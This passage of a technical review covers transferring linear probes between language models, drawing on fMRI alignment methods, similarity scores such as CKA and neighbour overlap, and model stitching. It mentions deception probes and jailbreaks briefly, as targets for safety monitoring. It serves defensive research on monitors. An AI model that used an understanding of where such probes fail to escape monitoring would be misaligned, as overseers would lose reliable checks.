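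### Recent results with little data from the new person

Alignment is most useful when a new person can spend only a short time in the scanner. Encoding models do the reverse of decoders and predict each voxel's activity from the words a person hears. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) trained encoding models on reference participants who had listened to five hours of stories. They then fitted a ridge map from the reference brains to a new participant's brain and multiplied the models by this map to get an encoding model for the new participant. Because an encoding model outputs brain activity, its predictions go forward through the map, from the reference brains to the new one, as a steering vector does.

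With 24 minutes of data from the new participant, the transferred model reproduced most of the detail in a map of word meanings that otherwise took five hours of that person's data. It predicted responses to an unheard story better than a model trained only on the participant's 24 minutes, and it kept some advantage even with more than three hours of data. For each voxel, Tang and Huth also compared the 20 words that the transferred model predicted would excite it most with the five-hour model's top 20. The overlap was small in absolute terms, but it exceeded 10%, or about two words in 20, compared with 0.19% expected by chance. The study had only four participants, each of whom took a turn as the new one.

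Tang and Huth also fitted the map on silent films and used it to transfer models of language. Twenty minutes of film recovered many details of the five-hour map, with the main errors in visual and auditory cortex. For concepts represented in both vision and language, researchers can therefore fit a map on one kind of material and use it on a very different kind.

Other systems learn the alignment and the decoder together. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) maps each person's brain activity into a common space through a linear layer, which it trains jointly with the rest of the decoder. MindEye2, which reconstructs the picture a person is looking at, was trained on about 250 hours of scans from seven people. According to *VoxelFormer* (2025), one hour of scans from a new person was then enough to produce reconstructions comparable to those of an earlier model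 trained on 40 hours from one person. But the entire MindEye2 model is retrained on that hour, so this does not test whether a fixed decoder transfers.

Scores can also be low. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes each brain response by its similarity to the responses to a set of reference images, and uses these similarities to match responses across eight people. It scores the matches by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. Pairs of people scored between 0.07 and 0.19, well above the baselines but far from a reliable match.

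### Aligning people who saw different things

All the maps so far need paired responses, which most fMRI datasets lack because different laboratories show people different things. Connectivity hyperalignment uses anatomy to form the pairs instead. Each row of the matrix now represents a target region elsewhere in the brain and contains the correlation of every local voxel with that region. A region's row in one person corresponds to the same region's row in another, whatever the two were doing in the scanner. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, for example, used 360 target regions. The Procrustes steps are the same as before.

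Guntupalli and colleagues applied this to 20 people who had rested in the scanner. Connectivity profiles correlated at 0.35 across people after a strong conventional alignment and at 0.66 after connectivity hyperalignment. Two sessions from the same person correlated at 0.64, so other people's data predicted a person's profile about as well as that person's own second scan did. The alignment also helps with responses to a film, but on the test with 15-second segments it reached 10.4%, compared with 13.7% for an alignment fitted on the responses themselves. Some researchers now combine the two kinds of alignment. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* fitted such a hybrid on an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applied it to recordings from a different experiment.

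*Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted brain responses to fill in for images that a person hasn't seen. For each person, the researchers train a network to predict that person's response to any image, then fit a linear map between one person's real or predicted responses and another's. They tested this on all 56 ordered pairs of eight people. Maps fitted on 700 images that both people had seen predicted the second person's activity with a correlation of 0.429. Maps fitted on images that only one of them had seen needed about 1,600 images to do slightly better, at 0.435.

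Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, judge the map by what a decoder reads from its output. They begin with a reference person, for whom they have trained a linear decoder that predicts features of the image on the screen. (The features are activations in VGG19, an image-recognition network.) The decoder stays fixed while they train a converter Φ, a small neural network that turns a new person's activity xᵢ into a pattern of activity for the reference person's voxels. The converter minimises

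sumᵢ sumₗ ηₗ ‖vᵢₗ − (Wₗ Φ(xᵢ) + bₗ)‖²

where vᵢₗ holds the true features of image i at layer l of VGG19, Wₗ and bₗ are the decoder's weights and constants, and ηₗ balances the layers. A conventional converter would instead compare its output with the reference person's measured response to image i, which exists only if the reference person has seen that image.

Among five people, features decoded through the converter were about as accurate as those decoded within a person, and more accurate than those from a ridge converter. Accuracy hardly changed when the two people's training images had no categories in common. Across 94 pairs of people from different datasets, reconstructed images were only slightly harder to identify than within-person ones. One of the three datasets warrants some caution because its training and test images overlap in content. The team used up to 6,000 samples, or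 about 13 hours of scanning, but 300 samples collected in 40 minutes were enough to produce recognisable images.

A flexible converter might learn to produce patterns that the fixed decoder reads correctly but that aren't realistic brain activity. To check, Wang and colleagues applied a second decoder, trained on the reference person to predict features from a different image model, and it worked nearly as well as the first. The converted patterns also resembled the reference person's measured activity about as closely as a ridge converter's did. These results are encouraging, although both decoders describe the content of the same pictures.

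This method needs labels, which is a drawback for probe transfer. The converter learns from the true features of every image the new person sees. A version for language models would need labelled examples from the target model to train its map, so it can't be used to transfer deception probes.

### How brain alignment fails

A map between brains can fail when it is fitted on too narrow a set of experiences. Haxby and colleagues report that rotations fitted on a controlled experiment with a few kinds of stimulus may be good enough for that experiment but don't generalise well to others. Rotations fitted on responses to a film do generalise, and with them, decoders trained on other people classified still images of objects, faces and animals at least as well as decoders trained on the same person.

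Part of the explanation is that the data determine a rotation only along the directions that the stimuli excite. In ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, about 35 dimensions were needed to capture the information in responses to an hour of film. The contrast between faces and objects, one of the most studied in the field, made up only 7% of the variation in those responses. A map fitted on faces and objects alone would therefore be poorly determined along most other dimensions.

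Kilmarx and colleagues tested this by leaving fingers out of the alignment and then asking the decoder to recognise all four.

| Fingers used to fit the alignment | Accuracy on all four fingers | Accuracy on the omitted fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 88.8% | – |
| Three | 80.6% | 69.3% |
| Two | 66.5% | 56.9% |
| One | 35.6% | – |
| None (anatomical alignment) | 46.0% | – |

A map fitted on three fingers was useful for the fourth, but a map fitted on only one finger did worse than alignment by anatomy alone. Kilmarx and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on people with phobias, which resembles the safety problem more closely than most of this work. Researchers used other people's brain activity to infer how a feared animal would appear in a participant's brain, without showing that participant the animal. They aligned participants on the other 39 of 40 categories, which gave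 the alignment much more variety than three fingers could.

Too few paired examples can cause a similar failure, even when they are varied. ProMises, a version of Procrustes that favours matches between nearby voxels, has a fast variant that first compresses each person's data to as many dimensions as there are paired examples. Barbarant and colleagues show that the final map can then have no more dimensions than that. One of their tests used 40 paired recordings to align the whole cortex, so the map discarded any part of a new pattern outside those 40 dimensions. ProMises did worse than anatomical alignment, even when set to use only anatomy, because the compression also affected the anatomical information. In the test with 27 categories, its accuracy was 7.5%. Jeganathan and colleagues fitted their maps on an hour of film and found no significant difference between ProMises and their own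 blended method. This suggests that ProMises did poorly in the earlier tests because there was too little data, not because it favours nearby voxels.

Ridge maps between language models have the same limit. A map fitted on 500 texts keeps at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions and deletes the rest.

Smoothing raises correlations, which can make a map look better than it is. Suppose that a voxel's signal and its noise each have a variance of 1, and that two people share the signal but not the noise. Their correlation is 0.5. If each person has four neighbouring voxels with the same signal and independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the correlation to 0.8, even though the alignment hasn't improved. Barbarant and colleagues saw signs of this when they set their own method to ignore brain activity and match voxels by position alone. It still produced higher correlations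 than ordinary anatomical alignment, which they attribute to smoothing.

Guntupalli and colleagues tested how much of their method's improvement came from filtering noise. Their rotations give less weight to noisy voxels, so they applied that filtering without realigning anything. In the film data, filtering alone raised the correlation between people's connectivity profiles from 0.15 to 0.22, whereas the full method raised it to 0.67. Most of the improvement therefore came from alignment. Decoding accuracy is less sensitive to smoothing than correlation is, which is one reason to judge a map between language models by how well the probe works rather than by how well the map predicts activations.

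A common space can also discard what is particular to one person. *Duala* (2026) warns that projecting everyone into a learned common space can distort the differences between categories for new people. Ferrante and colleagues suggest thinking of brain activity as a shared concept plus an individual perception, and say that their alignment may capture only the concept and treat the perception as noise. Removing the individual part might even help the decoder, which never learned to use that variation.

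The individual part does contain some signal. Haxby and colleagues found that the differences between people that remain after hyperalignment are smaller than those that remain after anatomical alignment, but are more consistent across recordings and better predict general intelligence. A full rotation of a person's data keeps these differences, and the shared response model can isolate them by subtracting the shared part. But training a decoder on other people provides no information about what these differences mean. Nearly all the decoders in these studies read something the experimenter controlled, such as the picture on the screen or the finger to press, which is the counterpart of a text property. A model-state property is more like a difference between two people watching the same scene, and the decoding results provide little evidence that a map can transfer a detector for such a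 difference.

### What carries over to language models

Brain recordings are noisy, and much of the success of shared spaces comes from averaging out that noise. Kumar and colleagues say a decoder trained on other people sometimes beats a person's own because the shared space filters out noise and because several people provide more training data than one. Only the second reason applies to language models. A model that reads the same text twice computes essentially the same activations, so measurement noise doesn't degrade a native probe. If a map fails to predict part of a model's activation, the missing part is therefore something the model computed rather than noise.

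Separately trained language models also lack a common anatomy. When functional alignment between brains is poor, researchers can still match them by position, which alone gave 46% accuracy in the finger study, but these models have no such fallback. Searchlights, penalties on distance and connectivity targets have no direct equivalent between them either, because all three depend on knowing roughly which parts correspond. Models trained from a common base are an exception, because their coordinates mostly match. For them, a blend like the one Jeganathan and colleagues used, which pulls the map towards leaving every coordinate unchanged, might work better than a map fitted from scratch.

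The main advantage of language models over brains is that paired data is easier to collect. Ferrante and colleagues had 952 shared images, from a dataset that took many hours of scanning per person. A developer with access to two language models can run as many texts through both as the computing budget allows. The developer therefore doesn't need methods that work without shared stimuli, and can easily collect more pairs than there are coordinates. More pairs don't guarantee variety, though. A million harmless encyclopedia passages might still fail to activate the directions that a jailbreak or a lie would.

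## Does a high similarity score mean that a probe will transfer?

A high similarity score is weak evidence that any particular probe will transfer. The score summarises in one number how similar two models' activations are on the same texts. Computing it requires no labels or fitted map, so a developer could use it to screen pairs of models before trying to transfer a probe. But the score covers everything the activations contain, and a safety concept may be a small part of that. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measuring how similar two systems are from bridging them, which means bringing both into a shared space. Transferring a probe requires bridging the two models, which a similarity score alone doesn't do.

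### Three similarity scores

Researchers can't compare activations of different widths coordinate by coordinate, so they compare relations among texts. They run both models on the same n texts and, for each model, fill an n-by-n table with a number for every pair of texts. The two tables are the same size even when the models' widths differ.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, each model's table lists the dissimilarity between its activations for every pair of texts. A common choice is the squared distance, which for texts i and j is ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² in the source and ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² in the target. The score is the correlation between the two tables over all pairs. It is high if, for example, two insults lie close together and far from a recipe in both models.

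Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. Let S and T hold the centred activations of the two models, with one column per text, as in the formulas for fitting a map. The tables are K = SᵀS and L = TᵀT, and the linear version of the score is

CKA = sumᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(sumᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · sumᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1. Comparing distances between texts is closely related to comparing their inner products, because the squared distance between texts i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ is their inner product. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) note in *Centered Kernel Distance* that the two comparisons are equivalent once researchers centre the rows and columns of the distance tables.

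Nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less of each table. For every text i, let Nᵢ be the set of the k texts nearest to it in the source and Mᵢ the corresponding set in the target. Then

overlap = (1/n) sumᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

If k is 10 and the two sets share three texts on average, the overlap is 0.3.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a model's activations changes none of the three scores. Neighbour overlap also doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the remaining texts are arranged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that distorting the distances between texts while preserving their order can bring CKA close to zero, even though every text keeps the same neighbours. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models solely because they use different scores.

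### Why unrelated models can score well above zero

Raw CKA gives a positive score even to models that have nothing in common. Xiong and colleagues trace part of this bias to the diagonals of the tables, where each text is compared with itself. Those entries are never negative, so their products can raise the score but never lower it.

The size of the bias depends on how many dimensions the activations fill. Suppose a researcher shuffles the texts for one model, so that the pairing no longer means anything. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA after shuffling as

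√(P_S · P_T) / (n − 1), where P_S = (sumᵢ Kᵢᵢ)² / sumᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²

and P_T is the same quantity for L. P is the participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of dimensions. With 1,024 texts and 500 effective dimensions in each model, the shuffled score would average 0.49. For neighbour overlap, the corresponding figure is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, and it doesn't depend on the models at all.

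Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to compensate. Its average after shuffling is zero. Some bias can remain when the models share structure, because Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. For small samples, they recommend the squared distance between the two centred tables, because that distance has an unbiased estimator.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

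In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the best-known argument that models are becoming more alike. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that produces them.

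They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best available representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also work through an idealised case. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best representation f satisfies

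f(x) · f(y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] + constant

where P(x, y) is the probability of x and y occurring close together. The logarithm measures how much more often this happens than it would by chance. These probabilities belong to the events themselves, so a model trained on images and a model trained on text end up with the same inner products, up to a constant. In that ideal case, the centred activations of one model would be a rotation of the other's, and a Procrustes map would transfer every linear probe perfectly.

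Real models are much further apart. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more benchmark tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models, using captions and images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Yet the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also cite evidence from stitching, a functional test that feeds the output of one model's early layers into the later layers of another.

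Huh and colleagues say that two models can't converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. Two language models reading the same text have the same information about whether it is toxic, but not about whether the target model is about to answer wrongly. So even if their convergence hypothesis is right, it supports transferring probes for properties of the text much more than probes for properties of the model's state.

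### The 2026 recalibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers computed the scores. Larger models are usually wider, which raises the score that CKA gives to unrelated activations. They are also usually deeper, which matters because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and comparing more pairs tends to produce a higher maximum by chance.

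Their correction applies the whole procedure to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the items for one model, using the same shuffle at all its layers, and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the maxima exceed.
4. Report (maximum − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the real maximum is below τ.

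Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They therefore conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

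The main reply is that the calibration can itself remove a real trend. Shi and colleagues point out that the CKA expected from shuffled data differs between layers, because some layers fill more dimensions than others. The threshold for the maximum follows the layers with the highest shuffled score, even when the best real match is somewhere else. If that threshold grows faster with model size than the real maximum does, the trend shrinks or reverses. They measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models in four families:

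| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Debiased CKA has an expected shuffled score of zero at every layer, and calibration changed its trends by no more than 0.06. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

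This is a good objection to the claim that global convergence has disappeared, but it isn't strong evidence that it is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each come from three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. The trends also depend on a seemingly minor choice of preprocessing. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used. When Shi and colleagues instead scaled each activation to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

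*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that contrasting neighbour overlap with CKA mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and compares only which items are related, while CKA is global and compares numerical values. To separate these differences, the researchers compare minimum spanning trees, which link all the items using the smallest total distance. The overlap between trees also rose with capability after calibration. The trend weakened when the shared links also had to agree in length, and the same happened with neighbours. The researchers take this to mean that models converge on which items are related, even at a global scale, but much less on distances.

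The global part of that conclusion is doubtful. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared between the trees of vision and language models. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures whether the models agree on each item's nearest neighbour.

### Neighbour overlap depends on how many items there are

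The evidence from neighbours also has a weakness, because the overlap can fall as the number of items grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 and increased the number of images and captions from which neighbours could be drawn. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car image may be the few other vehicles, in both the vision model and the language model. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption that mentions the same make of car in the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. When they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the size of the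 collection, the overlap stayed roughly stable, as you would expect if the models share only coarse structure.

This criticism applies less when both models are language models. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues got a similar result with pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seeds. The overlap within these pairs hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, while the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But such pairs are an easy case, and a safety probe usually has to move between models that differ in much more than their seeds.

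If two models share only coarse structure, a probe for whether a text is about sport might still transfer. A probe for XSTest might not, because it has to separate a question about killing a person from one about killing a Python process.

### How a score of 0.99 can miss a concept

Even an unbiased similarity score computed on unlimited data wouldn't show whether a given probe transfers. Suppose the source model encodes two features, a and b, and the target model encodes a and c. All three features are uncorrelated, with variance 10 for a and variance 1 for each of b and c.

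Linear CKA can also be written in terms of covariances:

CKA = ‖STᵀ‖² / (‖SSᵀ‖ · ‖TTᵀ‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing each matrix by the number of texts turns it into a covariance matrix and leaves the ratio unchanged. Between the models, the only covariance that isn't zero is that of a with itself, which is 10, so the numerator is 10² = 100. Within each model the variances are 10 and 1, so each norm in the denominator is √(10² + 1²) = √101. The score is 100/101, or about 0.99.

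A source probe for a transfers perfectly, but a source probe for b, with weights (0, 1), does not. To transfer the probe for b, a developer has to predict b from a and c, and neither is correlated with b. The best linear prediction is the average of b for every text, so the transferred probe gives every text the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. If the features are fully independent, a nonlinear map does no better. A Procrustes rotation would pair b with c, and the probe would then detect c, which predicts b no better than guessing.

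The loss barely lowers CKA because CKA squares the variances. Feature b has a tenth of the variance of feature a, so it contributes only a hundredth as much to the source's norm. RSA on squared distances has the same problem, and it also gives 0.99 for normally distributed features.

The mismatch does lower neighbour overlap, because a text's nearest neighbours must resemble it in a and b in the source model but in a and c in the target. With normally distributed features, 1,000 texts and k = 10, a text near the average shares only about 17% of its neighbours between the two models. But this low score would be just as misleading to someone who wanted to transfer the probe for a.

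CKA can also be low when every probe transfers. Suppose both models encode the same 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, except that the target multiplies one feature by 100. A linear map can undo this scaling exactly, so no probe loses accuracy. But linear CKA is only about 0.10, because the scaled feature makes up almost all of the target's variance and only a hundredth of the source's.

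### What CKA is an average of

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA can be interpreted in terms of probes. Each of the n texts has a label of +1 or −1, and z is the list of labels. The probe for each model uses the weights whose scores best match the labels, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In their version of this problem, the best weights for the source are proportional to Sz, which is the sum of the activations of the positive texts minus the sum of those of the negative texts. Since the activations are centred, Sz points along the mean difference between the two classes.

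Applying these weights to the source's own activations gives the scores SᵀSz = Kz. The target's native probe for the same labels gives Lz. The agreement between the two probes is the inner product of their scores:

(Kz) · (Lz) = zᵀKLz

Linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between two models' native probes when a coin toss decides each text's label. The numerator, sumᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ, is the average agreement, and the denominator rescales it by how strongly each model's probes agree with themselves.

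This is a real link between similarity and probes, but it gives little information about a chosen concept, for two reasons. Almost none of the random labellings correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as toxicity or sentiment. And the average counts labellings that produce large scores more heavily, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. In the example, using labels that can take any value and have a fixed total size, the contributions are:

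| Labels follow | Source agrees with itself | Source agrees with target |
|---|---|---|
| Feature a | 100 | 100 |
| Feature b | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 100 |

CKA depends only on the totals. Harvey and colleagues also define best-case and worst-case agreement, which are the levels of agreement on the labels where two models agree most and least. Neither reveals the missing feature, because in the example they are 100 and 0, the same as if the target were identical to the source. The worst case is 0 even for identical models because, with more texts than features, some labels are unrelated to anything either model encodes.

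The similarity score also depends on the penalty. If the penalty applies to the size of the probe's scores instead of its weights, the similarity score becomes the average of the squared canonical correlations. In the example, the canonical correlations are 1 for a and 0 for the remaining pair, so the average is 0.5. The same two models are 99% similar by one standard measure and 50% similar by another. Procrustes distance is stricter than an average over probes, since Harvey and colleagues prove that a small distance between suitably normalised activations guarantees a small average disagreement, but it does not guarantee a small disagreement for every probe.

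A better check would start from the concept that the probe detects. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing models on one fixed set of labels may be fruitful, and for transfer, the source probe's scores can serve as those labels. Moving a probe through a ridge map already amounts to training a probe on the target model to predict these scores, so a developer only needs to check the predictions on text that wasn't used for fitting. In the example, the correlation between predicted and actual scores would be 1 for the probe for a and 0 for the probe for b. This check needs no other labels, but the text must contain enough examples of the concept.

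### An experiment that measured both

In 2026, a newcomer to the field measured both CKA and probe transfer in six small language models and posted the experiment on an online forum. The models had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The researcher ran 10,000 passages of general text through each model, recorded activations at nine depths and computed debiased CKA for all 81 pairs of layers.

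For the four pairs of models from different families, the highest score was between 0.18 and 0.22 and the average was between 0.05 and 0.11. None of 500 shuffles reached these scores, so the similarity is real but weak. For the two Llama models, the highest score was 0.91 and the average was 0.61. The highest score came from the earliest layers, where a shared tokenizer probably explains much of the similarity, but the final layers also scored 0.89.

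The researcher then fitted linear maps on the general text and used them to transfer probes for three concepts, from Gemma to Qwen and from the smaller Llama to the larger one. The results are accuracies, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Concept | Gemma to Qwen | Llama 1B to Llama 3B | Native probe on Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (sport or not) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | 0.64 | 0.74 | – |
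| Sentiment | about 0.50 | up to 0.75 | 0.86 |

Probes transferred much better between the Llama models, which have high CKA, than between Gemma and Qwen, which have low CKA. We would expect this if CKA were useful for screening, but it compares only two pairs. The Llama models also share a developer and a tokenizer, either of which could raise both CKA and transfer. The differences within each pair are more informative. Gemma and Qwen have one CKA score for the chosen layers, and no single score for a pair could have predicted that the topic probe would transfer moderately well while the sentiment probe failed completely.

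The failure on sentiment is weak evidence for a general rule. This was the researcher's first interpretability project, done alone after about four weeks in the field, and it tested transfer between only one pair of models from different families. Fitting the map on the topic task's own texts should have helped, but it reduced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.50, which suggests a problem with the maps. Lee and Kondor's sentiment probe transferred almost intact from a larger Qwen model to Mistral. The forum result may therefore reflect small models or poorly fitted maps as much as a real lack of shared structure.

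## What does stitching two models together show?

Stitching shows whether one network can use another's activations, but a successful stitch doesn't prove that the two networks hold the same information. To stitch two networks together, researchers run the first layers of one, pass the activations through a small trained layer, and finish the computation in the other. They then measure how well the hybrid does its task. A similarity score only compares the two networks' activations, without testing whether one network can use the other's.

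The network that supplies the first layers is the sender, the one that finishes is the receiver, and the small layer between them is the stitch. If A₁ stands for the sender's first layers, T for the stitch and B₂ for the receiver's remaining layers, the hybrid computes

B₂(T(A₁(x)))

for an input x. Probe transfer has the same form. The target model supplies the activations, the alignment map acts as the stitch, and the source probe takes the place of the receiver's remaining layers.

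### Early experiments with image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to test whether image classifiers with different weights capture the same visual information. Their receiver, AlexNet, misclassified 43% of test images on its own. Replacing its first layers with another network's, without a stitch, raised the error above 99%. A trained linear stitch after the first layer brought it back to 43%, whether the sender was trained on the same photographs or on a different collection of scenes. With the stitch after the fifth layer, the error was 50% for the sender trained on the same photographs and 65% for the one trained on scenes. Early layers were therefore nearly interchangeable, while later ones depended more on what the sender had been trained to do.

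*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that hybrids of a base language model and its post-trained version produce fluent text even when no stitch transforms the activations passed between them. This fits the earlier finding that probes often work unchanged on successors of the same base model.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measured the "stitching penalty", the hybrid's error minus the receiver's own. Stitching together networks trained from different random starts produced almost no penalty at any layer. Stitching a network that had learned its features without labels into one trained on labelled images produced a penalty of at most about 5 percentage points. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

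The two measures can disagree because a stitch can discard information the receiver doesn't use. If a researcher adds 1,000 random coordinates to the sender's activations, CKA falls, but the stitch can give those coordinates zero weight. The result of stitching can also depend on which model is the sender. Bansal and colleagues improved a network trained on 10,000 images by giving it the first layers of one trained on 25,000. They took their results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations, like the happy families in Tolstoy's novel.

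Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stitch itself learns the task by stitching an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so a linear stitch can't make arbitrary activations useful. But this control doesn't cover a sender that is well trained on different information.

### Two ways to fit the stitch

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to fit the stitch. Task loss matching trains T so that the hybrid gives the right answers:

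minimise the average of loss(B₂(T(A₁(x))), y)

where y is the correct label or the receiver's own output. Direct matching ignores the answers. It trains T to reproduce the activations that the receiver's own first layers, B₁, compute on the same input:

minimise the average of ‖T(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖²

With a linear T, direct matching is a least-squares problem, the same one that researchers solve to fit an alignment map.

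Lenc and Vedaldi trained their stitches on the task, as did Bansal and colleagues. Lenc and Vedaldi had already noticed that this can give different results from fitting a map to activations. In a related experiment, they used linear maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, the maps trained on the task gave much lower classification error, even though the maps fitted to activations reproduced the activations better.

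Task loss matching would defeat the purpose of transferring a linear probe. The transferred probe has weights Gᵀw, and for any nonzero w, setting G = wvᵀ/‖w‖² makes those weights equal to any chosen v. Training G on the target's labels therefore amounts to training a native probe, and it would work equally well if w were random. The brain converter that Wang and colleagues trained carried a similar risk, which is why their check with a second decoder mattered.

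### How a stitch can succeed without shared information

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Model Stitching* that a stitch may work without reproducing the receiver's normal activations. They fed activations from late in one image classifier into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitches were finding different activations that led to the same answers.

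In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with networks they knew relied on different information. One network had learned to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it relied on shape. Another had learned to recognise the background colour behind random digits. The researchers then trained a stitch from the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had its own background colour. At all five points where they tried the stitch, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone.

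The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits. They stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, with each colour standing for one digit class. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on real digits. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sender with random noise, which they made by choosing ten random vectors, one per class, and scattering 6,000 samples around each.

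With larger networks, the results depended more on where the researchers placed the stitch. The last column of this table shows the receiver's accuracy on its own task, counting only its single best guess.

| Sender and receiver | Stitch before the first block | Before the third block | Before the final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into a photo classifier | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
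| Photo classifier into a birdsong classifier | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Classifier trained on photos with altered textures into a photo classifier | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of their successes. If the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each class, a linear stitch can move each cluster to a place that the receiver's remaining layers assign to the right class. What the clusters are based on doesn't matter. When the researchers spread out the noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. Clustering would also explain why Bansal and colleagues' control failed to stitch, since an untrained network doesn't sort images by class.

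The failures are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that a stitch may fail because no good linear map exists or because training didn't find one. They used one learning rate and 20 rounds of training throughout, so some of the low scores in the table could come from poor training.

### What direct matching repairs

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether the two ways of fitting a stitch meet the basic requirement that a layer be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. They also checked whether each layer's best match in a second network, trained from a different random start, was the layer at the same depth. The networks were convolutional image classifiers with 8 blocks and small vision transformers with 12. The table shows how often each method chose the right layer.

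| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Two networks, convolutional | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted to activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

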